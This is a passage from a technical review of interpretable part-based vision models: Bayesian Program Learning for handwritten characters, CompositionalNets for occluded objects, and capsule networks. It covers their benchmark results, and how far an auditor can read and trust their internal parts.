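log P(new image | T) ≈ log Σₖ wₖ max_θ P(new image | θ) P(θ | ψₖ)

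where wₖ is the weight of the k-th program. A T with a leaning stem needs only a small adjustment. A plus sign fits badly, because its stem would have to begin well above the bar. In an example that Lake and colleagues published, programs inferred from one image scored −646 on another drawing of the same character and −1,276 and −1,794 on two different characters.

An auditor could move the stem's starting point to the left end of the bar, run the program and check that it now draws a Γ. The auditor could also predict which new images the edited program will accept. A program for the plus sign would show a limit of the vocabulary. Relations specify only where a stroke begins, and the bar of a plus begins to the side of the stem, so the program would probably list the two strokes as independent, without recording that they cross.

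BPL's scores need more caution than its strokes, because its ranking of parses may well be useful but its stated confidence is not. In the published example, the best parse had a log probability of −505 and the runner-up −593, or odds of about 10³⁸ to 1. Lake and colleagues found that even small differences between parses can produce such lopsided weights, which they attribute more to the generative model than to the search. When BPL had to draw new examples, they instead weighted ten parses by rank, which gives the best one about 34% of the weight.

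### One-shot classification, then and now

In the main test, a person or program saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. There were 400 trials over ten alphabets, and guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong on 4.5% of trials, BPL on 3.3%, and a standard convolutional network on 13.5%. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, was wrong on 8.0% when distorted copies of its training images were added to its training. The human error rate is probably too high, since the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

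Lake and colleagues also removed BPL's ingredients one at a time. Without compositionality, the model had to draw each character as a single continuous curve, and its error rate rose to 14.0%. They disrupted learning-to-learn (using experience with old characters to learn new ones) by tripling the variation that BPL allows between drawings of one character. This raised the error rate to 11.0%.

Neural networks took several years to catch up on the original task. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) gave the Recursive Cortical Network's error rate as 7.3% in their progress report, *The Omniglot challenge*. They also retrained a prototypical network, which compares each image with an average for each class, but it did no better than the convolutional network of 2015. The network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021), which uses attention to match regions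 of two images, then beat both BPL and people. The table gives error rates for models trained on the original background characters, without rotated or distorted copies.

| Model | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network | 2.5% | 21% |

The attention network made no errors when it could assume that the 20 test images in a batch showed 20 different characters. BPL and the human participants did not have that information. With only five alphabets, BPL kept a large lead until Polis and Ilin added rotated copies of the characters as extra classes, which cut their network's error rate to 4.9%. Lake and colleagues object to this augmentation because most people learn to write only one or a few alphabets. Their objection is reasonable if the goal is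 to model human learning, but rotating images takes little effort if the goal is only to recognize characters.

Most published Omniglot scores come from an easier test, in which the candidates belong to different alphabets. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites a 2022 method that is 98.7% accurate with 20 candidates. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) merges the background and evaluation alphabets and then splits them again, so its results can't be compared with the 2015 results either. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, describe deep networks as close to optimal on one-shot classification. Accuracy is therefore no longer a reason to prefer BPL, except perhaps when background data are very scarce.

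### Human or machine?

Unlike most of these networks, which can only classify, BPL can also draw, and Lake and colleagues tested its drawings on human judges. Each judge saw a character and two sets of nine new examples of it, one drawn by people and one by BPL, and had to pick out BPL's set. The researchers rendered both sets in the same ink so that judges couldn't identify the source from the look of the lines. Judges were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. Their accuracy was higher against the weakened models, at 65% for the single-curve version and 80% for the version with too much variation.

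In a second test, people and BPL each invented a character to suit an unfamiliar alphabet. Judges identified the machine 49% of the time. But when the researchers assigned BPL's characters to the wrong alphabets, a different group of judges also scored 49%. Some of these judges took a mismatch in style as a sign of a computer, and others as a sign of a person. The people also had only three seconds to draw each character, which kept them from making elaborate designs that would have revealed that a person drew them. BPL's characters evidently looked plausible, but the test provides little evidence about whether they matched an alphabet's style.

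BPL chooses its strokes almost independently, so when it invents characters without an alphabet to imitate, the strokes can overlap in ways that real strokes rarely do. The researchers corrected for this by resampling 4,000 invented characters to get 200 whose overlap and spread of ink were closer to those of real ones. Judges still identified the machine's characters 57% of the time. A version that reused whole strokes from earlier characters lowered this to 51%.

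### How much the researchers built in

Lake and colleagues say that they "prewired" BPL's causal representations. They defined strokes and sub-strokes, chose the four kinds of relation and wrote the renderer. BPL learned the primitives, the frequencies and the amounts of noise, but it learned the primitives from recordings of the pen strokes behind every background image. It therefore did not learn its vocabulary from images alone, though it does infer from a single image how a new character breaks down into that vocabulary. The vocabulary is fixed after training, whereas the program libraries of systems such as DreamCoder grow as the systems solve problems.

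In the 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues reply that people don't learn characters from scratch either, since they already know a lot about drawing. This seems like a sound defense of BPL as a theory of human learning. It is less helpful to anyone who wants readable concepts in chest X-rays, which have no equivalent of the recorded pen strokes that BPL learns from.

In *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022) introduced DooD, a model that learns by reproducing images, without recorded strokes. Given an image, DooD proposes a curve, renders it and then moves on to what remains to be drawn. On the original one-shot task it was 73.5% accurate, against 96.7% for BPL. The lack of recorded strokes may not explain the whole gap, because BPL also checks each match in both directions and DooD does not. A similar model with parts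 but no explicit strokes scored 14.5%.

DooD still defines a stroke in advance as a smooth curve with a few control points. When Liang and colleagues replaced the curve renderer with a neural network, strokes blurred or went missing. With the curve renderer, a model trained only on handwritten digits could redraw Japanese characters and doodles of cars. A DooD program gives the reader a list of curves, but training does not directly reward matching a person's stroke order or direction. Recursive neural programs, another method for learning parts from images, have the same problem.

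Zou and Kurtz went further and used no background characters. Their method fits a small number of Gaussian clusters to the inked pixels of a single character, and judges largely could not tell its drawings from human ones. They acknowledge that its classification accuracy is below that of the best methods. Its parts are patches of ink with no pen path, so an auditor has less to check.

### Replacing the rules with networks

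The unnatural overlaps come from BPL's assumption that strokes are nearly independent. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models*, replaced that assumption with three neural networks. One uses the canvas so far to predict where the next stroke will begin, another predicts its path, and the third predicts whether the drawing is finished. An ordinary renderer adds each stroke to the canvas before the next prediction. On new alphabets, this model predicted people's drawings slightly better than networks with less structure. On new characters from familiar alphabets, a network that treated each drawing as one long pen movement did best in two of three comparisons. The built-in structure seems to help most when the test characters are very different from the training data.

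*Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) turned this into a full generative neuro-symbolic model (GNS), which can infer strokes from an image. The characters it invents are structured more like real ones than samples from BPL's basic prior are. It had a 5.7% error rate on the one-shot task, making about ten more mistakes than BPL in 400 trials. Some of its strokes also join imprecisely.

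GNS still outputs a list of strokes, but its program for a T no longer includes the phrase "along stroke 1, halfway". The stem starts there because a network assigned that location a high probability. To learn why, an auditor would have to put different bars on the canvas and see how the prediction changes. This is a small interpretability problem in an otherwise readable model, and it is easier than usual because earlier strokes can influence later ones only through the canvas.

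### Alien figures and people's assumptions

Handwritten characters have fairly fixed parts in fairly fixed positions, but many concepts are looser. The concept of a pair, for example, applies to both shoes and gloves. Zhou, Feinman and Lake studied such concepts in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, using "alien figures" made of up to three angular shapes joined at their edges. Participants saw a few examples of a category such as "dax" and judged whether other figures belonged to it.

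The model's concepts are programs in a small language. One program takes a part, x, from a set and attaches it to a copy of itself, which covers every figure made of two identical parts. The prior favors short programs. If h is a program and |h| is the number of figures it can produce, then k examples that fit h have the likelihood

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ᵏ

Suppose "any two parts" covers 400 figures and "two identical parts" covers 40. Three examples of identical pairs are then 10³, or 1,000, times as likely under the narrower concept, because under the broader one it would be a coincidence that all three pairs were identical.

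The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.84 without variables such as x, and to 0.81 without concepts of the form "anything containing this part". A baseline that used features from a trained image network reached only 0.58, but the Bayesian model was given the parts as symbols and did not need to find them in pixels. A fairer baseline, which compared written descriptions of the same parts, reached 0.81.

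Zhou and colleagues fitted the grammar's probabilities to the participants' answers, so each probability measures an assumption that people appear to make. The probability that a concept ignores orientation was 0.999. Participants accepted rotated figures even after several examples that all pointed the same way. They also readily accepted new ways of joining the parts. Few models represent a bias so plainly, though the number has this meaning only within the researchers' grammar.

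The extra flexibility makes programs harder to read, because a reader needs more training to follow a program with variables and sets than a list of strokes. Even with that flexibility, the grammar did not capture how people liked to complete a pattern when they created their own examples, for instance by supplying the one orientation missing from a set. The researchers therefore turned again to a version with neural networks inside.

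### Auditing a stroke program

The best evidence on whether BPL's strokes mean what their label says comes from movies of characters being drawn. Lake and colleagues showed judges a person and BPL drawing the same character, and the judges identified the machine 59% of the time. The figure rose to 71% when the researchers scrambled the order and direction of BPL's strokes. BPL's strokes are therefore fairly, but not perfectly, realistic as movements. The label "sub-stroke" has weaker support because it relies on pauses in the recording, which can also happen when the mouse slips.

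Whether BPL's explanations are faithful depends on the task. Lake and colleagues removed the model's learned preferences for particular shapes and positions, along with every relation except "independent". The classification error rate rose from 3.3% to 3.5%, one extra mistake in 400 trials. An explanation such as "BPL recognized this T because the stem begins along the bar" would therefore be misleading, since the model does about as well without such relations. The result is also hard to reconcile with Feinman and Lake's view that symbolic relations are key to BPL's accuracy. But when the model invented characters in the style of an alphabet, the same removal raised judges' success at spotting its characters from 49% to 69%, so the learned preferences and relations do matter for that task.

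Retraining changes BPL's primitives a good deal. With five background alphabets, it used 350 primitives instead of 1,250, so "primitive 17" may not mean the same thing in two libraries. Accuracy barely changed. Feinman and Lake compared parses of nine drawings of one simple character that people had all divided the same way. BPL gave an unlikely division for two of the nine, while GNS was consistent. For a character that people draw in several ways, BPL gave the same division every time, while GNS varied. GNS's networks made its parses more like people's but harder to explain.

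BPL covers a very small domain very well, that of thin lines on a blank background. Even within this domain, Lake and colleagues list things that people see and BPL does not represent, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional crossbar of a 7. Every step from pixels to program in BPL is explicit, with no trained network in between, whereas in GNS neural networks determine each stroke's position and path.

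The clearest example of correction also comes from GNS. Feinman and Lake examined its failures and found cases where the strokes inferred from one drawing could not be adjusted to fit another drawing of the same character. The model lets curves bend and shift between drawings, but it does not let discrete features, such as the number of strokes, change. This could cause trouble when, for example, someone writes a T sometimes in two strokes and sometimes in one. Feinman and Lake said the next step was to let such features vary. They could identify the problem by looking at the strokes, though they had also built the model.

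## CompositionalNets: a part model on top of an image classifier

Unlike BPL's handwritten characters, a street photograph contains shadows, reflections, textures and objects standing in front of one another, and a renderer that reproduced all this would be very hard to run in reverse. CompositionalNets avoid this problem by using an ordinary image classifier to process the pixels and fitting a compositional model to the classifier's internal activations. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, and Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested it on more networks and tasks in a longer article with the same main title. Their main goal was to recognize partly hidden objects, but they also argued that the model's parts are interpretable.

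### From a feature map to parts

A convolutional network such as VGG-16, a standard classifier of the 2010s, turns a photograph into a feature map, a coarse grid with a long list of numbers (a feature vector) at each position. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the vectors at its lower left describe the lower left of the photograph. The classifier's last layers then turn this map into a score for each label. A CompositionalNet replaces those layers with a part model and keeps the rest of the network, known as the backbone.

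The parts come from clustering the feature vectors of the training images. After scaling every vector to length 1, the researchers describe each cluster with a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The probability of a feature vector f under cluster k is

p(f | k) = exp(σ μₖ·f) / Z

where μₖ is the center of the cluster and μₖ·f measures how closely f points in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The constant σ, set to 30, makes the probability fall off quickly. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to one center and 0.7 to another is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the first. The researchers call the clusters vMF kernels. Image patches that strongly activate the same kernel often look alike, and the published examples include the top of a bicycle wheel, the tail fin of an airplane and a number sticker on a car.

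Each class has four templates, which specify where the kernels should appear. For class y and template m, the probability of the feature vector at position i is

p(fᵢ | y, m) = Σₖ αᵢₖ p(fᵢ | k)

where the weight αᵢₖ is the share of kernel k expected at that position. In a template for cars seen from the side, the tire kernels would have large weights near the two lower corners. A front view needs a different template. The training images have class labels but no pose labels, so the algorithm starts by grouping images of a class in which the same kernels are active in similar places.

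The result is a two-layer And–Or graph, with templates as And-nodes and classes as Or-nodes, but it lacks the relations in Zhu and Mumford's clock grammar. Given the class and template, the model treats every position as independent, so it can represent where wheels usually are but not that a car's two wheels should match.

### Explaining away a hidden wheel

If a trash can hides the rear wheel, the side-view template fits badly at that position, and the mismatch could make the model reject the correct class. CompositionalNets therefore include an outlier model for occluders, the things in front of an object. It has five versions, learned from photographs that contained none of the target objects. Some mostly fit plain surfaces and others fit textured ones. Each version uses the same kernel weights at every position in the image, because an occluder can appear anywhere.

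At each position, the CompositionalNet uses whichever explanation fits better, the object or the occluder:

s(y, m) = Σᵢ max[log p(fᵢ | y, m) + log(1 − q), log p(fᵢ | occluder) + log q]

Here q is a fixed prior probability that a position is hidden. The score for a class is the highest of its four template scores, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose a photograph shows a car from the side with a large cardboard box in front of its rear wheel. The table gives invented log-likelihoods for four positions, which already include the terms for q.

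| Position | Car | Bus | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield | −2 | −5 | −6 |
| Door | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Front wheel | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Rear wheel (behind the box) | −14 | −7 | −5 |

Without the occluder column, the car scores −20 and the bus −19. The bus scores higher because its template has flat paneling where the car's has a wheel, and the box is also flat. With the occluder column, both classes use −5 at the hidden last position, so that position no longer affects the choice between them. The car now scores −11 and the bus −17, which makes the photograph about 400 times as probable under the car model.

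The calculation also produces a map of what is hidden, in which the score at each position is the occluder's log-likelihood minus the object's. For the car, the score is +9 where the box hides it and −4 elsewhere. The model so learns to locate occluders from class labels alone, without anyone outlining them in the training images.

### Recognizing half-hidden vehicles

Kortylewski and colleagues built CompositionalNets on VGG-16 and on two newer backbones, ResNet50 and ResNext. They tested the networks on vehicle photographs from PASCAL3D+ with other objects pasted over the vehicles, and on MS-COCO photographs of vehicles that were occluded in the original scene. None of the training images in these tests had added occluders. Each cell below gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first by the ordinary network and then by a CompositionalNet built on that network's last feature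 layer.

| Images | Share hidden | VGG-16 | ResNet50 | ResNext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+ | none | 99.2 → 99.3 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| | 20–40% | 93.8 → 96.9 | 91.0 → 96.9 | 94.5 → 98.0 |
| | 40–60% | 79.6 → 88.1 | 73.4 → 88.7 | 76.7 → 93.0 |
| | 60–80% | 62.2 → 72.8 | 58.3 → 72.9 | 55.9 → 83.3 |
| MS-COCO | none | 99.1 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.2 | 99.5 → 99.0 |
| | 20–40% | 88.7 → 92.5 | 92.7 → 95.2 | 92.9 → 94.8 |
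| | 40–60% | 78.8 → 87.3 | 86.9 → 91.8 | 87.6 → 93.5 |
| | 60–80% | 63.0 → 82.2 | 67.1 → 89.0 | 73.9 → 91.8 |

The part model loses almost no accuracy on unobstructed vehicles and helps more as more of the vehicle is hidden. The last row covers only 73 photographs, so the gap between 73.9% and 91.8% is 13 images. That gap nearly disappears when the training images have occluders pasted over them. ResNext then correctly classifies 89.0% of the most heavily hidden vehicles, two photographs fewer than the CompositionalNet built on it. As with the RCN and CAPTCHAs, training on altered images provided much of the benefit of the special structure.

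The advantage is also smaller with more varied objects. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a CompositionalNet correctly classified 94.2% of unobstructed objects, compared with 97.1% for a ResNext trained on images with random squares cut out. With 60–80% of each object hidden, accuracy fell to 16.0% for the CompositionalNet and 10.5% for the ResNext.

An ablation showed that much of the robustness depends on training the part model to be generative. Besides a penalty for wrong labels, the training includes two terms that reward the kernels and templates for making the observed features probable. Without these terms, average accuracy on PASCAL3D+ fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, about the same as for plain ResNext. The model still had its kernels, templates and occluder model, so an auditor can't tell from the architecture alone whether the templates describe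 objects or have become an ordinary classifier's weights.

### Corner votes and blue skies

Finding an object in a scene is harder than labeling a cropped photograph, because the detector also has to draw a box around the object. Detectors at the time often used a separate network to propose boxes. When an object is partly hidden, those boxes tend to cover only the visible part, so the template is off-center. Kortylewski and colleagues instead used compositional voting. They learned extra templates for the features expected around an object's center, top left corner and bottom right corner, and slid each over the feature map. A visible front wheel can then help locate the rear corner of a car even if that corner is hidden.

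Voting greatly improved detection. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how well a detector finds objects without false alarms. On unobstructed MS-COCO vehicles, a CompositionalNet scored 60.0 with proposed boxes and 89.4 with voting. The part model is therefore more sensitive to position than its success with missing parts might suggest.

Detection also exposed a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the right answer in the training images but not always elsewhere. Photographs of airplanes usually contain blue sky, and the original templates learned the sky along with the wings. When the wings were hidden, the sky could produce a detection where there was no airplane. The researchers therefore learned separate templates for the object and its context:

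p(fᵢ) = ω p(fᵢ | context) + (1 − ω) p(fᵢ | object)

With object and context weighted equally (ω = 0.5), average precision for vehicles that were 60–80% hidden was 40.4. It rose to 59.6 at ω = 0.2 and was 54.4 with context switched off. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 24.6, or 45.6 when its training images included pasted occluders. A generative objective doesn't remove shortcuts by itself, since a good model of airplane photographs should include the sky. It helped here that context such as the sky had a separate term whose weight could be reduced.

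Some generative classifiers need no separate discriminative backbone. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, can classify a photograph by adding noise to it and testing which label best helps the model remove that noise. This method scores the whole image, so an airplane's wings and the sky behind it should both count, whereas a discriminative network can learn to ignore the wings if the sky is enough to predict the label. But the sky still raises the score for "airplane", and an ordinary diffusion model has neither a list of parts nor a separate weight for context.

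### When better features make a worse map

The occlusion maps look convincing and clearly show the outlines of people and trees in front of cars. In the first tests, at a false alarm rate of 20%, CompositionalNets beat an earlier compositional model by 19% on patches of noise, 12% on white boxes, 8% on pasted objects and 6% on textured boxes. The maps were scored only for photographs that the model had classified correctly, so the results don't show how good the maps are when the label is wrong, which an auditor would also want to know.

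In the longer article, CompositionalNets built on VGG-16 located occluders more accurately than those built on ResNet50 or ResNext, but the ResNext version was about ten points more accurate than the other two at classifying vehicles mostly covered by pasted objects. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that a model can handle a trash can in front of a wheel in two ways. The part model can detect the can and ignore that position, or the backbone can produce much the same features whether or not the can is there. ResNext seems to rely more on the second way, which leaves the part model less evidence of an occluder.

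This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits another result. CompositionalNets built on earlier layers of a network, which usually discard less information about the image, consistently produced better occlusion maps. If the conjecture is right, the occlusion map explains less of the model's success when the backbone is stronger, because more of the processing happens inside the backbone, where the map doesn't show it.

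### Parts made of features

A CompositionalNet is generative only down to the feature map. Sampling from it produces a grid of feature vectors, not a picture, so a person can't apply Grenander's test by looking for a car with a wheel on its roof. The part model also can't distinguish things that the backbone doesn't. If the backbone gives tires and round black speakers the same features, a "tire" kernel will match both.

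Kortylewski and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the parts are readable anyway. First, they found kernels for similar things in all three backbones, including the top of a bicycle wheel and the side of a school bus. Second, they used a method for labeling individual units of a trained classifier to compare the kernels with hand-drawn outlines of named parts. The kernels matched vehicle parts such as doors more often than the backbone's own units did, and matches with irrelevant parts such as "pot" and "cap" disappeared. Third, they compared the templates with recorded camera angles. Each template for cars, bicycles and buses covered a fairly narrow range of angles, although the airplane templates were more mixed.

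The pose result is the strongest of the three because the recorded angles were not used in training. The part test is more lenient because Kortylewski and colleagues restricted the possible labels to parts, so the test could not show that a kernel responded mainly to a color or a texture. They also note that the labels are coarse, with "windowpane" used for cars, airplanes and houses alike. A kernel for "the top of a bicycle wheel" represents a recurring patch, a smaller and odder unit than the wheel a person would name.

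### Newer rivals and three-dimensional successors

The original comparisons covered mostly vehicles and pre-2018 networks. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested 23 classes, including tigers, zebras and parrots, with real occlusion in video frames. They trained every model on unobstructed images only and tuned each one separately. The table gives the percentage correct on the subset of images that people also classified.

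| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Swin-B | 91.8 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The CompositionalNet had the lowest accuracy on hidden objects and the largest drop in accuracy of any model in the table. Swin-B, a transformer with no built-in parts, came fairly close to human accuracy. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that their scenes and classes were too varied for the part model. Animals are a likely reason, since four fixed templates cannot cover all the ways a tiger can bend. Kortylewski and colleagues had already named animals as a subject for further work.

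Members of the same research groups have since replaced the flat templates with three-dimensional ones. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents each class as a box with about 1,100 feature vectors spread over its surface. Training uses the recorded pose of each object to match points on the box to positions in the feature map. NOVUM estimates the pose of a new object through analysis by synthesis: it renders the box's features from many angles, then adjusts the best-matching angle until the rendered features fit the observed ones. On partly hidden objects, it came within 30 degrees of the correct pose 63.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the best ordinary classifier tested.

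NOVUM also beat newer networks at classification. With 60–80% of the object hidden, it was 59.2% accurate, against 50.9% for ConvNeXt and 46.2% for a small version of Swin. On photographs with unusual poses, shapes, backgrounds, textures or weather, it reached 85.2%, and the best of the other networks reached 64.2%. But NOVUM trains its features discriminatively, to tell one class and one point on the box from another, and it ignores the geometry of the box when it classifies an image. It matches each position in the feature map to the most similar vector among a class's or the background's. The arrangement of parts therefore shaped only the training, though someone who sees the colored box beside the answer "bus" could easily assume that it led to that answer.

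These results don't show whether a robustness gap remains against the large pretrained networks of 2026, because ConvNeXt dates from 2022 and the tests covered at most 12 classes. Swin-B came close to human performance on a more varied test without any part model, so the gap may no longer exist.

### Auditing the part model

The best data on whether the concepts are meaningful come from CAVE, a successor to NOVUM that Pham, Schiele and colleagues introduced in *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025). CAVE clusters each box's many vectors into a short list of concepts and classifies with those alone. They compared the image regions behind each concept with parts that people had outlined, and divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. CAVE had the highest average of ten methods, but it was only 0.152. Two regions of equal size with that score would share about a quarter of their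 area. CAVE's concepts also stayed on the same region of an object more consistently than any other method's, so a "rear wheel" concept would less often move to the front wheel. It did worse at keeping each concept to a single part. Pham and colleagues object that a sensible "wheel" concept loses points on this test if the outlines separate rim from tire. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the low overlap.

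Above the feature map, a CompositionalNet is as faithful as the license plate reader, because the class score is a sum over positions. An auditor can list what each position added and work out how the answer would change without it. But a position does not correspond exactly to one part of the photograph. Each feature vector depends on a wide area of the image, so a trash can in front of the wheel may also alter the features at the door. Removing the door's positions from the sum is therefore not quite the same as painting over the door in the photograph.

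The similar kernels in three backbones are some evidence of stability, but the researchers picked those examples by hand, and comparing backbones doesn't test whether repeated training runs produce similar kernels. The sensitivity to off-center boxes is a clearer weakness. Shifting the box slightly leaves the object unchanged but can move its parts away from their positions in the template.

The readable structure covers only the last step of the computation, after the backbone has done most of the processing. Using fewer parts also lowers accuracy somewhat. With 60–80% of the object hidden, CAVE scored 54.7%, against 59.2% for NOVUM with its full set of vectors. The difference is only 0.3 points when 20–40% is hidden.

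The context weight is the best example of correction. The researchers found that the model falsely detected airplanes in empty sky, gave the cause a separate term, and reduced the error by changing one number. They found a good value by trying three settings, which anyone with test images could do. An error inside the backbone would be much harder to fix. If tires and speakers have the same features, an auditor can rename the kernel or lower its weight, but separating the two would require different features.

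## Capsule networks and the search for their parse trees

A CompositionalNet adds a part model to a trained classifier. Capsule networks are a more ambitious attempt to make the classifier itself build a parse tree as it labels an image. The tree has to differ from image to image, which is awkward for a neural network because it has the same neurons and connections for every image, whereas an ordinary program can allocate memory for each new part it finds. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed carving the tree out of a fixed network "like a sculpture is carved from a rock". Each kind of part has its own group of neurons, called a capsule, and an image's parse tree consists of the active capsules and the strongest connections between them.

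An auditor could read such a tree off the network without searching for features afterwards. But this only works if training produces the tree, and six years later another group checked whether it does.

### Lengths, directions and votes

A capsule outputs a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, represents the probability that the part the capsule detects is present. Its direction represents the part's pose and other properties, such as the thickness of a stroke. If a wheel tilts, the direction should change and the length should stay the same.

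Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the layer above. The prediction, or vote, of part i for whole j is

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the part's vector and Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix. The matrix should encode how the part sits in the whole, for instance that a bicycle's front wheel is ahead of its pedals. This relation is the same from every viewpoint, so the network should not have to learn it again for each one. The whole then adds up its votes and shrinks the sum to a length below 1:

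sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ

vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × sⱼ / |sⱼ|

The coupling coefficient cᵢⱼ is the share of its output that part i sends to whole j. A part's shares add up to 1, and at first they are all equal. Routing by agreement then adjusts them. Each vote is compared with the whole's actual output by taking their dot product, which is large when the two are long and point the same way. The algorithm adds the result to a running score, bᵢⱼ, and recomputes the shares:

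bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

Suppose the parts are a wheel and a handle, the wholes are a bicycle and a wheelbarrow, and each vote is a vector of two numbers, invented here. Both parts vote (2, 0) for the bicycle, so they imply the same pose. For the wheelbarrow, the wheel votes (2, 0) and the handle votes (0, 2), so they imply wheelbarrows at right angles to each other.

On the first pass, each part sends half its output to each whole. The votes for the bicycle add up to (2, 0), which shrinks to a length of 0.80. The votes for the wheelbarrow add up to (1, 1), which shrinks to 0.67. The dot product of each part's vote for a whole with that whole's output is 1.6 for the bicycle and 0.94 for the wheelbarrow. Each part therefore sends e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.94), or 66%, of its output to the bicycle on the next pass. Two more passes widen the gap.

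| Pass | Share sent to the bicycle | Length of bicycle vector | Length of wheelbarrow vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Both parts now have the bicycle as their main parent, and the wheelbarrow has almost disappeared.

### The first capsule network

Sabour and colleagues' network, CapsNet, has 1,152 capsules in its first capsule layer and ten in its second, one for each digit. Routing happens only between these two layers, so its parse trees have two levels. Training rewards a long vector for the correct digit and short vectors for the others. During training, a small decoder network also reconstructs the image from the 16 numbers in the correct digit's capsule. CapsNet is therefore a discriminative network with a generative part that helps train it.

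The main tests used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a harder set in which two different digits overlap. The table gives error rates for versions with the decoder.

| | Ordinary network | CapsNet, one routing pass | CapsNet, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.39% | 0.29% | 0.25% |
| Overlapping digits | 8.1% | 7.5% | 5.2% |

Routing mattered most for overlapping digits, where the network had to assign each stroke to one digit or the other. The decoder could redraw the two digits separately. When Sabour and colleagues tried to make it reconstruct a 7 from an image of a 5 and a 0, it couldn't, apparently because the 5 and the 0 already accounted for the strokes. The benefit is less clear for single digits, where three routing passes did no better than one without the decoder.

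CapsNet was also more accurate than an ordinary network on distorted digits. Both were trained on digits that had been shifted but not otherwise distorted, and training stopped when each was about 99.2% accurate. On AffNIST, a set of digits that are also slightly rotated, sheared and resized, CapsNet was 79% accurate and the ordinary network 66%. Viewpoint-independent parts would be expected to give this kind of robustness, but the result does not show that CapsNet has such parts.

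CapsNets did less well on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Seven of them together had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as ordinary networks had when researchers first tried them on the dataset. Sabour and colleagues attributed this to the backgrounds. A capsule network does best when it can account for everything in the image, and the photographs contain too much for it to do that.

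### Looking for the tree in 121 networks

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether the parse trees exist. They trained 81 designs for AffNIST and 40 for CIFAR10, with one to eight routing layers. They examined the assumptions that the active capsules represent the parts in the image, whatever the viewpoint, and that the couplings represent which part belongs to which whole.

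If the couplings encode a parse, they should change with the image. A stroke that belongs to a 4 in one picture may belong to a 9 in the next. Mitterreiter and colleagues therefore recorded one capsule's couplings over many images and compared their variation with that of a perfect router, which always sends everything to a single target and chooses all n targets equally often:

routing diversity = (1/n) Σⱼ std(cⱼ) / √((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

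With 16 targets, a perfect router's couplings have a standard deviation of √(1/16 × 15/16), or about 0.242. If a capsule's couplings have a standard deviation of only 0.06, its diversity is about 0.25. Multiplying by 16 gives an effective choice of about four targets.

The model described in most detail has five capsule layers and was trained ten times to 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. A capsule counts as dead if its vector stays close to zero for every image, and the last column excludes dead targets.

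| Capsule layer | Living capsules | Share dead | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 of 16 | 0% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 63% | 3.8 |
| 5 (digits) | 10.0 of 10 | 0% | – |

In the middle of the network, where strokes should combine into larger pieces, a capsule effectively has fewer than two places to send its output. The route is nearly the same for every image. Larger models had even more dead capsules. In one, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead.

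A low diversity score may not be a problem. A saddle always belongs to a bicycle, so a saddle capsule should always have the same parent. But the information about the image would then have to lie in which capsules are active, and every first-layer capsule was active for every image, so none of them could indicate whether a part was present. The network still gets 99.2% of digits right with about six living capsules in its fourth layer, so much of what distinguishes a 4 from a 9 is probably in the directions of their vectors, which a diagram of active capsules and their connections would not show.

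To test the other assumption, Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, sheared, resized and shifted images, and checked whether each capsule's length stayed the same. The lengths matched less closely as the distortion increased, in every layer below the digits and also in the original CapsNet. Two nearly identical images could have visibly different trees. The lengths were already unstable in the first capsule layer, before any routing, so the backbone that supplies the capsules causes at least part of the problem.

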